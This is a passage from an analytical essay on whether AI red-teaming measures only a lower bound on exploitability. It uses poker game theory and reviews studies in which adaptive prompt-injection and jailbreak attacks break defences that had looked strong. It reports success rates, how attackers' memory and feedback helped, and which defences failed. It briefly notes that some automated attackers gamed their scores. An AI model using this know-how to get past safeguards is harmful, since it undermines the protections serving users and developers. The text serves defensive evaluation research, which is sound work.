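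Li and Huang's own defender uses the same method for detecting weaknesses, but before playing a new strategy, it computes the complete strategy's exploitability and rejects the strategy if that exceeds a fixed budget, which was 0.15 chips per hand in these tests. Against the deceptive opponent, it lost 0.009 chips per hand. Its expected loss can't exceed the budget, even if the opponent knows the current strategy and everything in the defender's memory. A mistaken model of the opponent can reduce the defender's profit, but the same limit on losses applies. Li and Huang found no violation in 36,000 hands across three small games.

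A stateful defender has a guaranteed worst case if someone can check that no policy it may adopt exceeds a set level of exploitability. In Leduc hold'em this check takes about three milliseconds, because a computer can search the whole game. No comparable calculation exists for a large language model, so a developer who lets a model adapt to its users has to rely on testing some of the policies the model might adopt.

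### Secrets that outlast a match

A defender that never changes can still lose more than its one-match worst case if it is protecting a secret. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) traces the theory of such games to reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s. In their model, chance picks one of several games at the start. Only one player learns which game it is, and the two then play it repeatedly, seeing each other's moves.

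*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives an example with two possible games, A and B, each with probability one half. Let the informed player be the defender, who chooses top or bottom while the attacker chooses left or right. The defender's payoffs are as follows.

| Defender's choice | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
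| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a single match, the defender should choose top in game A and bottom in game B. The attacker doesn't know which game it is, and loses 1 by going left in A or right in B. Whichever way the attacker goes, the defender averages 1/2. No other rule guarantees more, so this rule's exploitability over one match is zero.

Now suppose the defender repeats it. After the first match, the attacker has seen whether the defender chose top or bottom, so it knows which game they are in. From then on, it goes right in game A and left in game B. The defender gets 0 in every later match, so its average over k matches is 1/(2k).

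The defender can do better by ignoring what it knows and flipping a fair coin between top and bottom every time. Its choices then reveal nothing, and it averages 1/4 whatever the attacker does. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, explain why no other strategy improves on this in the long run. If the defender even slightly favoured the choice that suits the true game, the attacker would eventually detect it and respond, and the later losses would outweigh the early gain. If the defender knows which match is the last, it can safely use the secret there, since the attacker has no later match in which to respond. This raises its average over k matches to 1/4 + 1/(4k).

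The proof in the previous section fails here because the matches are not independent. If the game were redrawn at random before every match, the simple rule would earn 1/2 each time, however long the attacker watched.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem gives the best long-run guarantee for any game of this type. Let u(p) be the value of one match when the defender ignores its information and the attacker believes that A has probability p. In the example, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when p is one half. The long-run guarantee is the height, at the starting probability, of the lowest curve that lies on or above u and never bends upward. The defender gains by revealing some of its information where u bends upward. In this example u never does, so the defender should reveal nothing.

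A defender sometimes does best by revealing part of the secret. In another of Renault's examples, a defender who reveals everything gets 0 in the long run, and so does one who reveals nothing. The best strategy is to pick a row at random once and play it in every match, choosing top with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B. An attacker who sees top then believes the game is A with probability 3/4, and is never sure enough to avoid losing 1 per match.

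The theorem concerns long-run average payoffs. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) notes that such games may have no value under other payoffs, because the most the defender can guarantee may be less than the lowest payoff the attacker can hold it to. The model also assumes that the attacker sees moves but never payoffs. Gilpin and Sandholm point out that players who saw their payoffs would quickly work out which game they were playing.

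That assumption fits attacks on AI models poorly, because a person attempting a jailbreak can usually see whether it worked. In the example with the 1/4 guarantee, an attacker who saw payoffs could choose left or right at random, and each match would have an even chance of exposing the game, whatever the defender did. The defender's long-run average would then fall to 0, even with the strategy that reveals nothing through its choices.

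Suppose a deployed assistant hands over a file to anyone who supplies a four-digit code, which the developer has put in its confidential instructions. An attacker who doesn't know the code has at best a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding on a single attempt. Over 20,000 attempts, though, the attacker can try each code in turn, find the right one after about 5,000 attempts on average, and use it every time afterwards, for an expected total of about 15,000 breaches. If the single-attempt chance were a ceiling on the average success rate, the expected total would be at most two. It would be two if the developer changed the code at random before every attempt.

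The bound holds if the developer computes exploitability against an attacker who already knows the code. But exploitability is then 1, the maximum, so the bound is uninformative. Assuming that the attacker starts without the code gives a low figure that is wrong for repeated attacks. A developer faces the same choice with a model that has an undiscovered weakness, where the attacker is looking for an input that works instead of a code. People who disagree about whether the bound holds may be describing the same attack, and disagreeing only about what the attacker should know at the start.

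### Which parts of a deployed system carry something over

A part of a deployed system carries state if its behavior depends on how earlier attempts went. The answers below are inferences from that test, with each conversation treated as one match. Products differ in which of these parts they have.

| Part of the system | Does it carry anything from one match to the next? |
|---|---|
| Frozen weights | No. The model responds to the same input with the same probabilities. |
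| Text earlier in the same conversation | No. It belongs to the current match. |
| Long reasoning before an answer | No, if the system discards it afterwards. |
| A filter with fixed rules | No. |
| Memory of a user's past conversations | Yes. An attacker can influence the policy that they meet later. |
| Flags on an account | Yes. They usually make the system more cautious. |
| A filter that developers retrain on recent traffic | Yes, and possibly for every user at once. |
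| Model updates | Yes, if developers make them in response to attacks. |
| Confidential instructions, codes and hidden thresholds | They stay the same, but an attacker's knowledge of them can grow. |

If a developer replaces the model on a fixed schedule, regardless of what attackers do, the policy changes but the system is not stateful. The average loss is then at most the average exploitability of the successive versions, weighted by the number of attempts each one faced. However, testing an old version gives no assurance about a new one.

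The bound already allows for an attacker who knows the model's entire policy, so hidden weights and hidden codes do not by themselves invalidate it. A secret is a problem only if the estimate of the worst case relied on the attacker not knowing it. A red team that tests a system without seeing its confidential instructions may produce such an estimate.

### State as a defence, and longer matches

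Supporters of the bound have a good reply to part of this argument, because memory can help the defender as well as the attacker. Suppose the matching-pennies player who shows heads 60% of the time switches permanently to a fair coin after 100 matches. This player's total expected loss is at most 20, however long play continues. Over 1,000 matches, that averages 0.02 per match, a tenth of the maximum for a player who never changes.

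Memory helped in poker too. An adaptive program chose among four of Johanson and colleagues' restricted responses according to its results so far. In matches of 1,000 hands, it won more than a fixed near-equilibrium program did, including against two competition programs that were not used to design it. A version that chose among ordinary best responses did badly against those two.

The benefit may take a long time to appear. Li and Huang tested their certified defender against twelve opponents that made small mistakes in many places, so their weaknesses were hard to confirm. The defender found enough evidence to exploit only one of them in 800 hands, five in 2,400 and seven in 5,000. A deployed model faces the same difficulty if its attackers look much like ordinary users. Flagging or banning an account doesn't require such detailed knowledge of the attacker, and a ban can stop further attempts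 until the attacker opens another account.

Another reply is that many supposed failures come from defining a match too narrowly. An attacker who gains a model's cooperation over twenty messages relies on the model's memory of the earlier ones, but if the whole conversation is one match, that memory is part of the match. The policy then has to cover every possible conversation, and its exploitability includes whatever an attacker can achieve by building up to a request gradually.

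The same approach extends to other kinds of memory. If a system remembers each user but keeps their memories separate, everything that happens on one account can count as a single match. If a filter learns from all users together, the match has to include all of them. At the extreme, the system's entire life is one match, and the bound holds trivially because there is no second match in which an attacker could use what they have learned.

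Each extension makes the worst case harder to estimate. A red team can start thousands of fresh conversations with a frozen model and count the breaches. It would have to reproduce months of use for every trial to test accounts this way, and it would need a copy of the whole service and its users to test a filter that learns from everybody.

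## The case that red-teaming measures only a lower bound

If a deployed model is frozen and keeps no memory, a red team can test it in fresh conversations as often as it likes. The number of breaches will still depend on who attacks it, and a red team has only the attackers it can hire, train or write.

Let τ′ be one of those attackers and σ the defender's policy. Since no attacker can do more damage than a best response,

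v − u(σ, τ′) ≤ v − min over τ of u(σ, τ) = expl(σ)

The red team can estimate the left side by running the attacker many times. If only breaches count, the left side is the attacker's success rate per attempt. Exploitability is at least that high and could be much higher. More runs with the same attacker make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to the right side. A second attacker might, because the red team can use whichever result is worse for the defender.

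A low attack success rate may mean that the defender is hard to breach or that the attacker is bad at finding breaches. *MetaPI* (2026), which turns ordinary tests of AI agents into prompt-injection tests, includes a clear case of a bad attacker. A GPT model in that role succeeded only 29% of the time because its safety training made it refuse to write the attacks. Someone who saw only that figure might have concluded that the defenders were hard to breach.

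### Poker, where the gap is known

Competitions between poker programs also give only a lower bound on how much a program can lose. For limit hold'em, however, Johanson and colleagues devised a way to calculate the exact amount, which lets researchers compare what a real opponent won from a program with what a perfect opponent would win.

Their program works through the game as an onlooker would see it, with the bets and the shared cards but no private hands, instead of visiting every state separately. At each point, a player may hold any of up to 1,326 hands, and the opponent can't tell which. The probabilities of the opponent's earlier actions are therefore the same whichever hand the player holds, so the program looks them up only once. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

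Three other changes shorten the calculation. When the players show their cards, only the order of the hands matters, so the program sorts the hands and works through the list instead of comparing every pair. Many deals differ only in their suits, and the program treats these as one. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent parts that can run on separate processors. The whole calculation, which is exact apart from rounding, would take 76 days on one processor but takes just over a day on 72.

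Johanson and colleagues applied this to seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table compares each program's average loss to Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, with its loss to a best response. Both losses are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 1 | 141 |
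| GGValuta | 7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | 37 | 318 |
| PULPO | 9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | 77 | 422 |

Five of these programs, including Rockhopper, played almost equally well, but their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399. A red team consisting only of Rockhopper would have estimated PULPO's exploitability at 9, about 2% of the true figure. It would also have ranked some programs wrongly, since GS6.IRO lost four times as much to Rockhopper as PULPO did but was less exploitable. A determined attacker would have done better than Rockhopper, which aimed to play close to equilibrium rather than to punish mistakes, but the losses to Rockhopper did not show how far they fell below the true exploitability.

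Testing only in a simplified setting can also hide rising exploitability in the full one. The developers of these programs couldn't train on the full game, so they trained on a smaller version that treats similar hands as identical. Johanson and colleagues measured exploitability at intervals during such training. It kept falling in the simplified game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, because the program was adapting to features that only the simplified game had. Similarly, a language model trained and tested on a fixed collection of known attacks could keep improving against them while becoming more vulnerable to others, though the poker result doesn't establish that.

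Johanson and colleagues also give a reason not to worry too much about the exact figure. They write that an opponent who didn't know the complete strategy in advance would be unlikely to win even the 135 from the least exploitable program. If so, the results of realistic attackers might be more useful than the true worst case, depending on how hard the weakness is to find and use. To win the full 135, a poker player needs the right reply in an enormous number of situations, but an attacker facing a language model may need only one input that works and can then pass it on to others.

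### Approximating a best response

No-limit hold'em is too large for an exact calculation, so researchers also have to rely on lower bounds for it. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) introduced local best response, a method that infers which cards a fixed program is likely to hold, searches a short way ahead, and uses a rule of thumb to estimate the rest of the hand.

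Every program it tested, including the second and third best in the 2016 competition, could be made to lose substantially more than the 0.75 big blinds per hand that a player loses by always folding. Programs that simplified the game by grouping cards together lost more than 3 big blinds per hand. These figures are lower bounds, so the programs are at least this exploitable. A small loss would have been much harder to interpret, because a better attack might still have found a large one.

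Timbers and colleagues compared local best response with their own trained attacker in no-limit hold'em with only four betting options. They tested both attackers against players so simple that each player's exact exploitability is known. The table gives the share of that exploitability each attacker found.

| Fixed player | Trained attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
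| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Acts at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each attacker missed about a third of a weakness that the other found almost completely. A researcher who had only one attacker and no exact figure couldn't have known that anything was missing. Using both and keeping the larger result would have found about 99% or more of the weakness in every case, which is a good reason to test with attackers that work in different ways.

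Timbers and colleagues also noticed that local best response sometimes won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also make two sizes of bet. A true best response never does worse with extra options, because it can ignore them. A result like this therefore proves that the attacker is winning less than a best response would, even when nobody knows the true worst case.

These poker attackers also had an advantage over most red teams because they could look up the fixed player's probabilities for any hand while they searched. A red team working through a chat window sees only the replies.

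### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr and colleagues chose four kinds of defence against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed attacks or weak automated ones. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work and let it adapt to the defender's responses.

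| Kind of defence | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; 98% for RPO |
| Training on examples of attacks | 96% for MetaSecAlign; 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ |
| Separate filters | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel's model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

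For most of these figures, a task counts as broken if any attempt succeeded, and many come from an automated search that could make up to 800 queries per task. The figures aren't comparable across the whole table because the defences had different goals and the researchers kept each defence's original test where they could.

The most informative comparisons keep the system the same and change the attack. The fixed attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests for agents, had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini, both without added defences and with each of seven, so its results could not distinguish a defended model from an undefended one. The adaptive search succeeded on 47% to 81% of tasks, depending on which of the same eight set-ups it attacked.

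The search also succeeded more often when it had details of the defence. It broke 76% of tasks protected by MELON without those details and 95% with them. MELON was the same in both tests, so the 76% reflected the attacker's lack of information as well as the defence's strength.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search broke 69%, and at least one participant broke each of them. Some of the participants' advantage came from there being so many of them. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search also ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped it considerably.

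Even so, the comparison shows why a red team should be careful about stopping when its results level off. The search usually stopped finding new breaches after 100 to 200 queries. People broke all the remaining scenarios, which might have looked secure from the search results alone.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test of a defence can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Tests can also overstate how exploitable a model is, because the lower bound holds only if the breaches are real. Some of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers learned to earn high scores without doing what the score was meant to measure, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

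Later studies found similar gaps with other search methods. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences that had kept a fixed attack's success rate close to zero, and its adaptive search succeeded against four of them. Against PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0% to 28% on an agent that used GPT-4o mini. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded on between 49% and 71% of tasks protected by PIGuard, depending on the underlying model. The two studies used different models and tasks, so a better search doesn't explain all of the difference, but neither result is an upper bound on attack success against PIGuard.

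*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had low attack success rates under fixed attacks. But the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, which the researchers had selected because they were vulnerable, so part of the increase could come from that selection.

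### One benchmark, taken apart

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) varied test conditions one at a time to find out which matter. They wrote 21 tasks in which a model does routine work, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to customers, while an attacker controls part of what it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played both attacker and defender in every combination. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

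The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback. The defender started each round with no memory of the earlier ones. Jain and colleagues call each series of rounds a battle and count it as a success for the attacker if any round produced a breach. They ran 945 battles, 315 against each of three defenders.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
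|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found nothing against two of the three defenders. The rates were still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to limit computing costs.

Later rounds gave the attacker both more tries and more information, so these figures can't separate their effects. If every round had succeeded independently at the first-round rate, at most about 5% of battles would have ended in a breach, compared with the 11.4% observed. But there were only three first-round successes, too few to rule out that the extra tries alone explain the increase.

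#### Attacker and defender memory

Jain and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every attacker had 15 attempts, but only some could see what had happened before. Attackers with that history won 13 of 36 battles, while those without it won none of 36, failing in all 540 attempts. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 wins to none is still a large difference.

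The benefit of history depended on which model was attacking. With history, Opus won 11 of 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won only 2 of 18. It's also unclear why history helped. An attacker with no record of its failures may write much the same thing 15 times, so memory could help just by preventing repetition, even if the attacker learns nothing about the defender's weaknesses.

In another experiment, the defender had a memory of earlier rounds. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, its successes fell from 31 of 54 battles (57.4%) to 17 of 54 (31.5%). This supports the argument that memory can protect a defender, but most of the improvement came from one task, extracting action items from meeting notes, where successes fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. In the other two tasks combined, they fell only from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36.

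The researchers then gave the attacker instructions suited to a defender that remembers, and its successes fell further, from 17 of 54 (31.5%) to 8 of 54 (14.8%). Chance may explain part of the drop. But a best-responding attacker can't do worse with better information, since it could ignore the information and play as before. So 31.5% is the better estimate of this defender's weakness, even though the attacker that achieved it had a false description of its opponent. A team that ran only the more realistic test would have reported about half that rate.

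#### When zero successes mean little

Opus was the strongest attacker in the main experiment, with 53 wins in 315 battles, compared with 38 for Gemini and 17 for GPT-5.4. But in a task where the defender plays a merchant in a game, Opus won none of its five battles against Gemini, while GPT-5.4 won all five. In a later experiment, Opus won 10 of 15 battles against Gemini on the same task. Its earlier failure to win was therefore very weak evidence of what Opus could do, and even weaker evidence of what a best response could do.

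A zero can also come from the scoring rule. In a task about confidential compliance information, the main rule found no breaches in 45 battles. A broader rule, which searched the whole reply for protected text, found 24. Some of those replies only repeated text that the attacker had supplied, so the true number is probably in between. Jain and colleagues say they don't treat their zeros as security ceilings.

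They also pooled the three attackers' results, which gave 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker. This is weaker evidence for using several attackers than it seems, because the pool had three times as many battles and any two inputs that weren't identical counted as distinct. If the best attacker had fought all those battles and succeeded at the same rate, it would have produced more distinct successful inputs than the pool. The merchant task is stronger evidence for using several attackers, because a weaker attacker succeeded there when the strongest one had failed.

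An attacker's success also depends on how developers set it up. In a public competition on the same tasks, every entrant used the same model, gpt-oss-20b, but wrote their own program to direct it. The best attacking program had a success rate 23 percentage points higher than the worst.

#### Reusing what an attacker has found

Jain and colleagues took the inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed them, unchanged, three times against each defender. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the defender that the attacker had originally beaten and 12% of the time against the other two.

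The 67% is relevant to Johanson and colleagues' remark that a real opponent is unlikely to win as much as a best response would. In these tasks, an attacker who had found a weakness could usually reuse it without learning anything more, and so could anyone who copied the inputs. The average success rate during the search doesn't reflect this because it includes the battles in which the attacker found nothing.

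The 12% suggests why fixed tests give such low figures, because even a list made up only of attacks that had worked on one model mostly failed on another. Transfer was uneven, however. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, but attacks that had worked on Gemini also worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

### Attempts, learning and the remaining distance

The difference between one attempt and the worst case has three parts, which the studies above often mix. Let S₁ be the share of tasks that an attacker breaks with one attempt. Let Sₖ be the share it breaks at least once in k attempts without feedback, and Lₖ the share it breaks in k attempts with feedback. Let Bₖ be the share that the best possible attacker would break in k attempts. Then

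Bₖ − S₁ = (Sₖ − S₁) + (Lₖ − Sₖ) + (Bₖ − Lₖ)

The terms on the right are the effect of more attempts, the effect of learning between them, and the remaining distance to a best response. None of the studies uses this formula, which follows from the definitions. In Jain and colleagues' experiment with attacker history, k was 15, Sₖ was 0% and Lₖ was 36%. In that sample, repetition added nothing and learning added 36 percentage points, so the remaining distance could be anything from 0 to 64 points.

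#### Learning

In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) also isolated the effect of the attacker's learning, using multi-turn jailbreaks. They varied what the attacker remembered about failed messages but kept the query limit the same. A task counted as broken if any of five runs of up to 20 queries succeeded. The attacker broke 51.1% of tasks when it remembered its failures and the reasons for them, and 36.1% when it didn't. Giving it the reasons in a different form raised the rate to 48.3%.

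Novikova and colleagues argue that repeated sampling can't explain the difference, because all three versions could retry equally often. Wallace and colleagues' comparison of sequential and independent queries in their GPT-Red work supports this argument. The defenders in Novikova and colleagues' memory experiment were GPT-4o and a small Llama 3 model, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

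Their attacker also had a flaw that made some defenders look stronger. It kept a new message only if a scoring model rated the reply riskier than any earlier one. Once a conversation reached a very high score without a real breach, almost nothing could beat that score, so the attacker discarded nearly every later message. The attack later succeeded in only 8.7% of these conversations, compared with 18.8% of those whose best score had stayed in the middle of the scale.

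Adaptation made almost no difference in one experiment, but the design left the attacker little room to learn. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed fraud scripts with an attacker that adapted its messages to the defender's replies. A defender that saw only the text complied unsafely in 7.5% of cases under both. The adaptive attacker began with the same message as the script, and the conversation ended as soon as the defender rejected it. The defender rejected the opening message in 77.5% of cases, so the two attacks could differ only in the remaining 22.5%. Even in those cases, the attacker based its next message mainly on whether the defender had rejected, questioned or complied with the last one.

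At the other extreme, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected prompt injections from real websites and tested them on AI agents that browse the web. The injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. When an attacker could revise them after each failure, the success rate averaged 79% across the agents and reached 95% for one. This comparison is more realistic, but the adaptive attacker gets more attempts as well as feedback, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the higher success rate.

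#### The distance that no campaign observes

A red team can't measure how far its attacks fall short of a best response, but a better attacker can establish a minimum for that gap. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people broke scenarios that the automated search had missed, and these made up 31% of all scenarios, so the search fell at least 31 percentage points short of what was possible. The people made a larger combined effort, so some of that gap might have disappeared if the search had had more attempts.

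*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker did better with fewer options. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, and would then have broken at least another 24% of scenarios. The restricted result therefore proves that the general attacker was not a best response, as with the poker attacker that won more when it could only fold or call.

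A defender's worst case is its lowest survival rate across all the techniques an attacker could use. A test that leaves some out takes the lowest rate from a shorter list, so it can only match the true worst case or overstate the defender's strength. A high attack success rate doesn't guarantee variety. In one study, a search that kept refining attacks that already worked succeeded more often than one that kept trying new ones, 45.5% against 40.0%, but it found 24 distinct vulnerabilities while the other search found 81.

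Their own program, AutoPI, tries every technique in a published list and then revises the attempts that fail. Against an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, it found successful attacks using over 90% of the techniques, while none of the other attackers they tested got beyond 65%. They warn that even these results do not set an upper limit on what attackers outside the scope of their study could do.

Damianakis and Psounis compare attackers using equal amounts of computation, because an attacker that has trained beforehand may need few attempts in the test, and counting attempts can hide some of that learning. With training included, an AutoPI attempt took 0.6 seconds of processor time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for the three rival attackers.

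| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: one round or 15 | Attempts and learning together |
| Jain and colleagues: attackers with or without history | Learning |
| Jain and colleagues: one attacker or three pooled | Attempts and variety of attackers together |
| Novikova and colleagues: failures remembered or forgotten | Learning |
| Jiang and colleagues: fixed or adaptive scripts | Learning within a conversation, with little room for it |
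| Chen and colleagues: injections replayed or revised | Attempts and learning together |
| *AutoDojo*: fixed or adaptive attacks | Attempts and learning together |
| *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*: fixed or adaptive attacks | Attempts, learning and choice of cases together |
| Nasr and colleagues: automated search or people | A minimum for the distance left by the search, though people made a larger combined effort |
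| Damianakis and Psounis: any technique or only one | A minimum for the distance left by the general attacker |
| Johanson and colleagues: a competition opponent or a best response | The whole remaining distance, in limit hold'em |

### Where an upper limit could come from

The claim that k attempts produce at most pk breaches on average requires p to be the success rate of the best possible attempt. A red team's own success rate is only a lower limit on p, so using it in the formula doesn't give an upper limit on average breaches. A confidence interval doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only to the attackers and tasks tested. Jain and colleagues give an upper limit of 9.6% at 95% confidence for the success rate of attackers without history, who won none of 36 battles, but attackers with history easily exceeded that limit.

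Progent, which works outside the model, was the only defence that withstood *AutoDojo*'s search. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers report attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% under adaptive attacks they designed. Two separate groups failing to break it is better evidence than one group failing, but that evidence covers only the attacks they tried.

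In limit hold'em, the upper limit comes from a calculation that covers every possible opponent. For an AI agent, it could come from a design that rules out some attacks. Nasr and colleagues left several such defences, including CaMeL, out of their tests. An agent with such a defence decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection in that text can't add new actions. The attacks were therefore certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The guarantee covers only tasks an agent can plan in advance, and Nasr and colleagues note that these defences make agents noticeably less useful.

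## Whether training against attackers lowers the true worst case

Designs that rule attacks out cover only some tasks, so developers also try to lower the worst case by training. An attacking model searches for breaches, the developers train the defender to resist what it finds, and the cycle repeats. This clearly makes the defender better at resisting that attacker. The dispute is over whether the resistance carries over to fresh attackers, meaning those trained or recruited against the finished defender. If it does, training may have lowered the defender's exploitability. Otherwise, the defender still has weaknesses where the training attacker didn't search.

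### Two theorems about equilibrium

People who think training against attackers lowers the true worst case can cite two theorems. Liu and colleagues, whose training method is called Self-RedTeam, prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of their zero-sum game responds safely to every prompt. In the game, an unsafe response earns the defender −1 and a safe one earns at least 0. Suppose some prompt y₀ gets an unsafe response at equilibrium. An attacker who always sent y₀ would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker can't gain by switching to that policy, so it must already be holding the defender to −1. But a defender that refused everything would average at least 0 against the same attacker, so the defender would gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

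This argument treats the defender as giving one fixed response to each prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. *MAGIC* points out that, for such models, the theorem guarantees only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0.

That is a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the equilibrium attacker always makes a harmful request, and the defender's best response is to refuse, which scores 0. This attacker never asks a certain harmless question, for which a helpful answer scores 1 and a dangerous one scores -1. A defender that would answer it helpfully half the time and dangerously the other half would average 0 on it. The attacker would gain nothing by switching to that question, so the pair is still at equilibrium, even though asking it would cause a breach half the time.

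*MAGIC* closes this gap with a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender must give the best possible response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Let M(y) be the highest reward any response to prompt y can earn. A defender that samples its responses averages M(y) only if every response it might give earns M(y), because a worse one would lower the average. If a refusal earns at least 0, then M(y) is at least 0, so every response the defender might give is safe.

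This proof assumes that the defender responds optimally to every prompt, and a defender trained alone would have the same guarantee if it did so. The practical reason to train against an attacker is that the attacker can find prompts on which the defender's responses aren't optimal yet.

### What the theorems assume

Both proofs require a safe response to be available for every prompt, normally a refusal. But a useful model mustn't refuse harmless requests, so Liu and colleagues limit the defender's policies in an appendix. Contrary to what they say, the theorem doesn't quite apply unchanged under these limits, because its proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything, which the limits forbid. The proof would still work if some permitted policy were safe on every prompt, but that policy would have to tell harmful requests from harmless ones however well an attacker disguised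 them, which is much of what the training is supposed to teach.

The reward model also has to be right, since "safe" in the theorems means only that the reward model scores a response as safe, and judges differ in what they score as safe. Using the judge WildGuard, Liu and colleagues found that 17.9% of the adversarial prompts in a standard test succeeded against their trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. *MAGIC* reports 25.5% for the Self-RedTeam version of the same model on the same test, using a different judge, Qwen3Guard. The untrained model's figures were 30.3% with WildGuard and 36.5% with Qwen3Guard, so Qwen3Guard seems stricter. If the judge used in training misses some type of harmful response, training does not penalize the defender for producing it.

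Finally, training has to reach the equilibrium. *MAGIC* describes computing an exact equilibrium as generally intractable for large language models, and Liu and colleagues say their theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. A model that samples its words also normally gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so it can't satisfy the stricter condition exactly.

An approximate equilibrium still guarantees something. Suppose neither player could gain more than ε by switching to another policy. The defender then does at most ε worse against the training attacker than it would by refusing everything, so it averages at least −ε. The best possible attacker can lower this by at most another ε. For every prompt y, therefore,

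average reward on y ≥ −2ε

If a breach scores −1 and everything else scores 0, no prompt can cause a breach more than 2ε of the time, or 2% when ε is 0.01. Neither paper gives this derivation, which is a small extension of Liu and colleagues' proof.

The value of ε is hard to know because it has to cover whatever the best possible attacker could gain, and training only shows that the attacker being trained has stopped improving. Suppose a defender responds safely to every prompt but one, and the training attacker never tries that one. Neither side can learn more from the other, so training looks finished. But an attacker who switched to that prompt would succeed every time, so ε is 1 and the guarantee rules nothing out.

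### How far the trained models fell short

These methods produced models that were safer but well short of equilibrium. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-14B. On one set of adversarial prompts, 74.2% succeeded against the original model, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks, and 37.2% after training against an attacker that adapted. An attack spread over several messages still succeeded on 62% to 80% of tasks across three trained models. The theorem doesn't cover that attack, because the game it describes has only one prompt and one response.

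*MAGIC* tested AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-prompt attack that its training game allows. The attack succeeded on 54.7% of tasks against the trained model, down from 75.0% before training. A defender at the game's equilibrium would have resisted the attack on every task, unless the judge in this test counted some responses as harmful that the training judge had accepted.

The same paper gives reason to doubt that an adaptive attacker always makes a defender safer. In one test, 12.7% of adversarial prompts succeeded against a defender trained with a frozen attacker, compared with 19.8% against a defender trained with the full method, in which the attacker adapts. But in another test, the defender trained with the frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of harmless requests, compared with 94.5% for the full method. In this comparison, the adapting attacker mainly helped the defender avoid unnecessary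 refusals.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI tried the same idea on a much larger scale with GPT-Red, an attacking model it announced in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues trained it with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and they describe this as the largest documented safety training run.

Each round of training starts with a task for a defending model, such as answering a question from search results, and a goal for GPT-Red, such as making the defender leak private data. GPT-Red controls one limited part of what the defender reads. It can try attacks on the defender and revise them based on the results, but only its final submission counts. Automatic checks reject submissions that break the rules. GPT-Red gets a reward if the defender fails, and the defender gets one for resisting the attack and completing its task. Training then updates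 both models.

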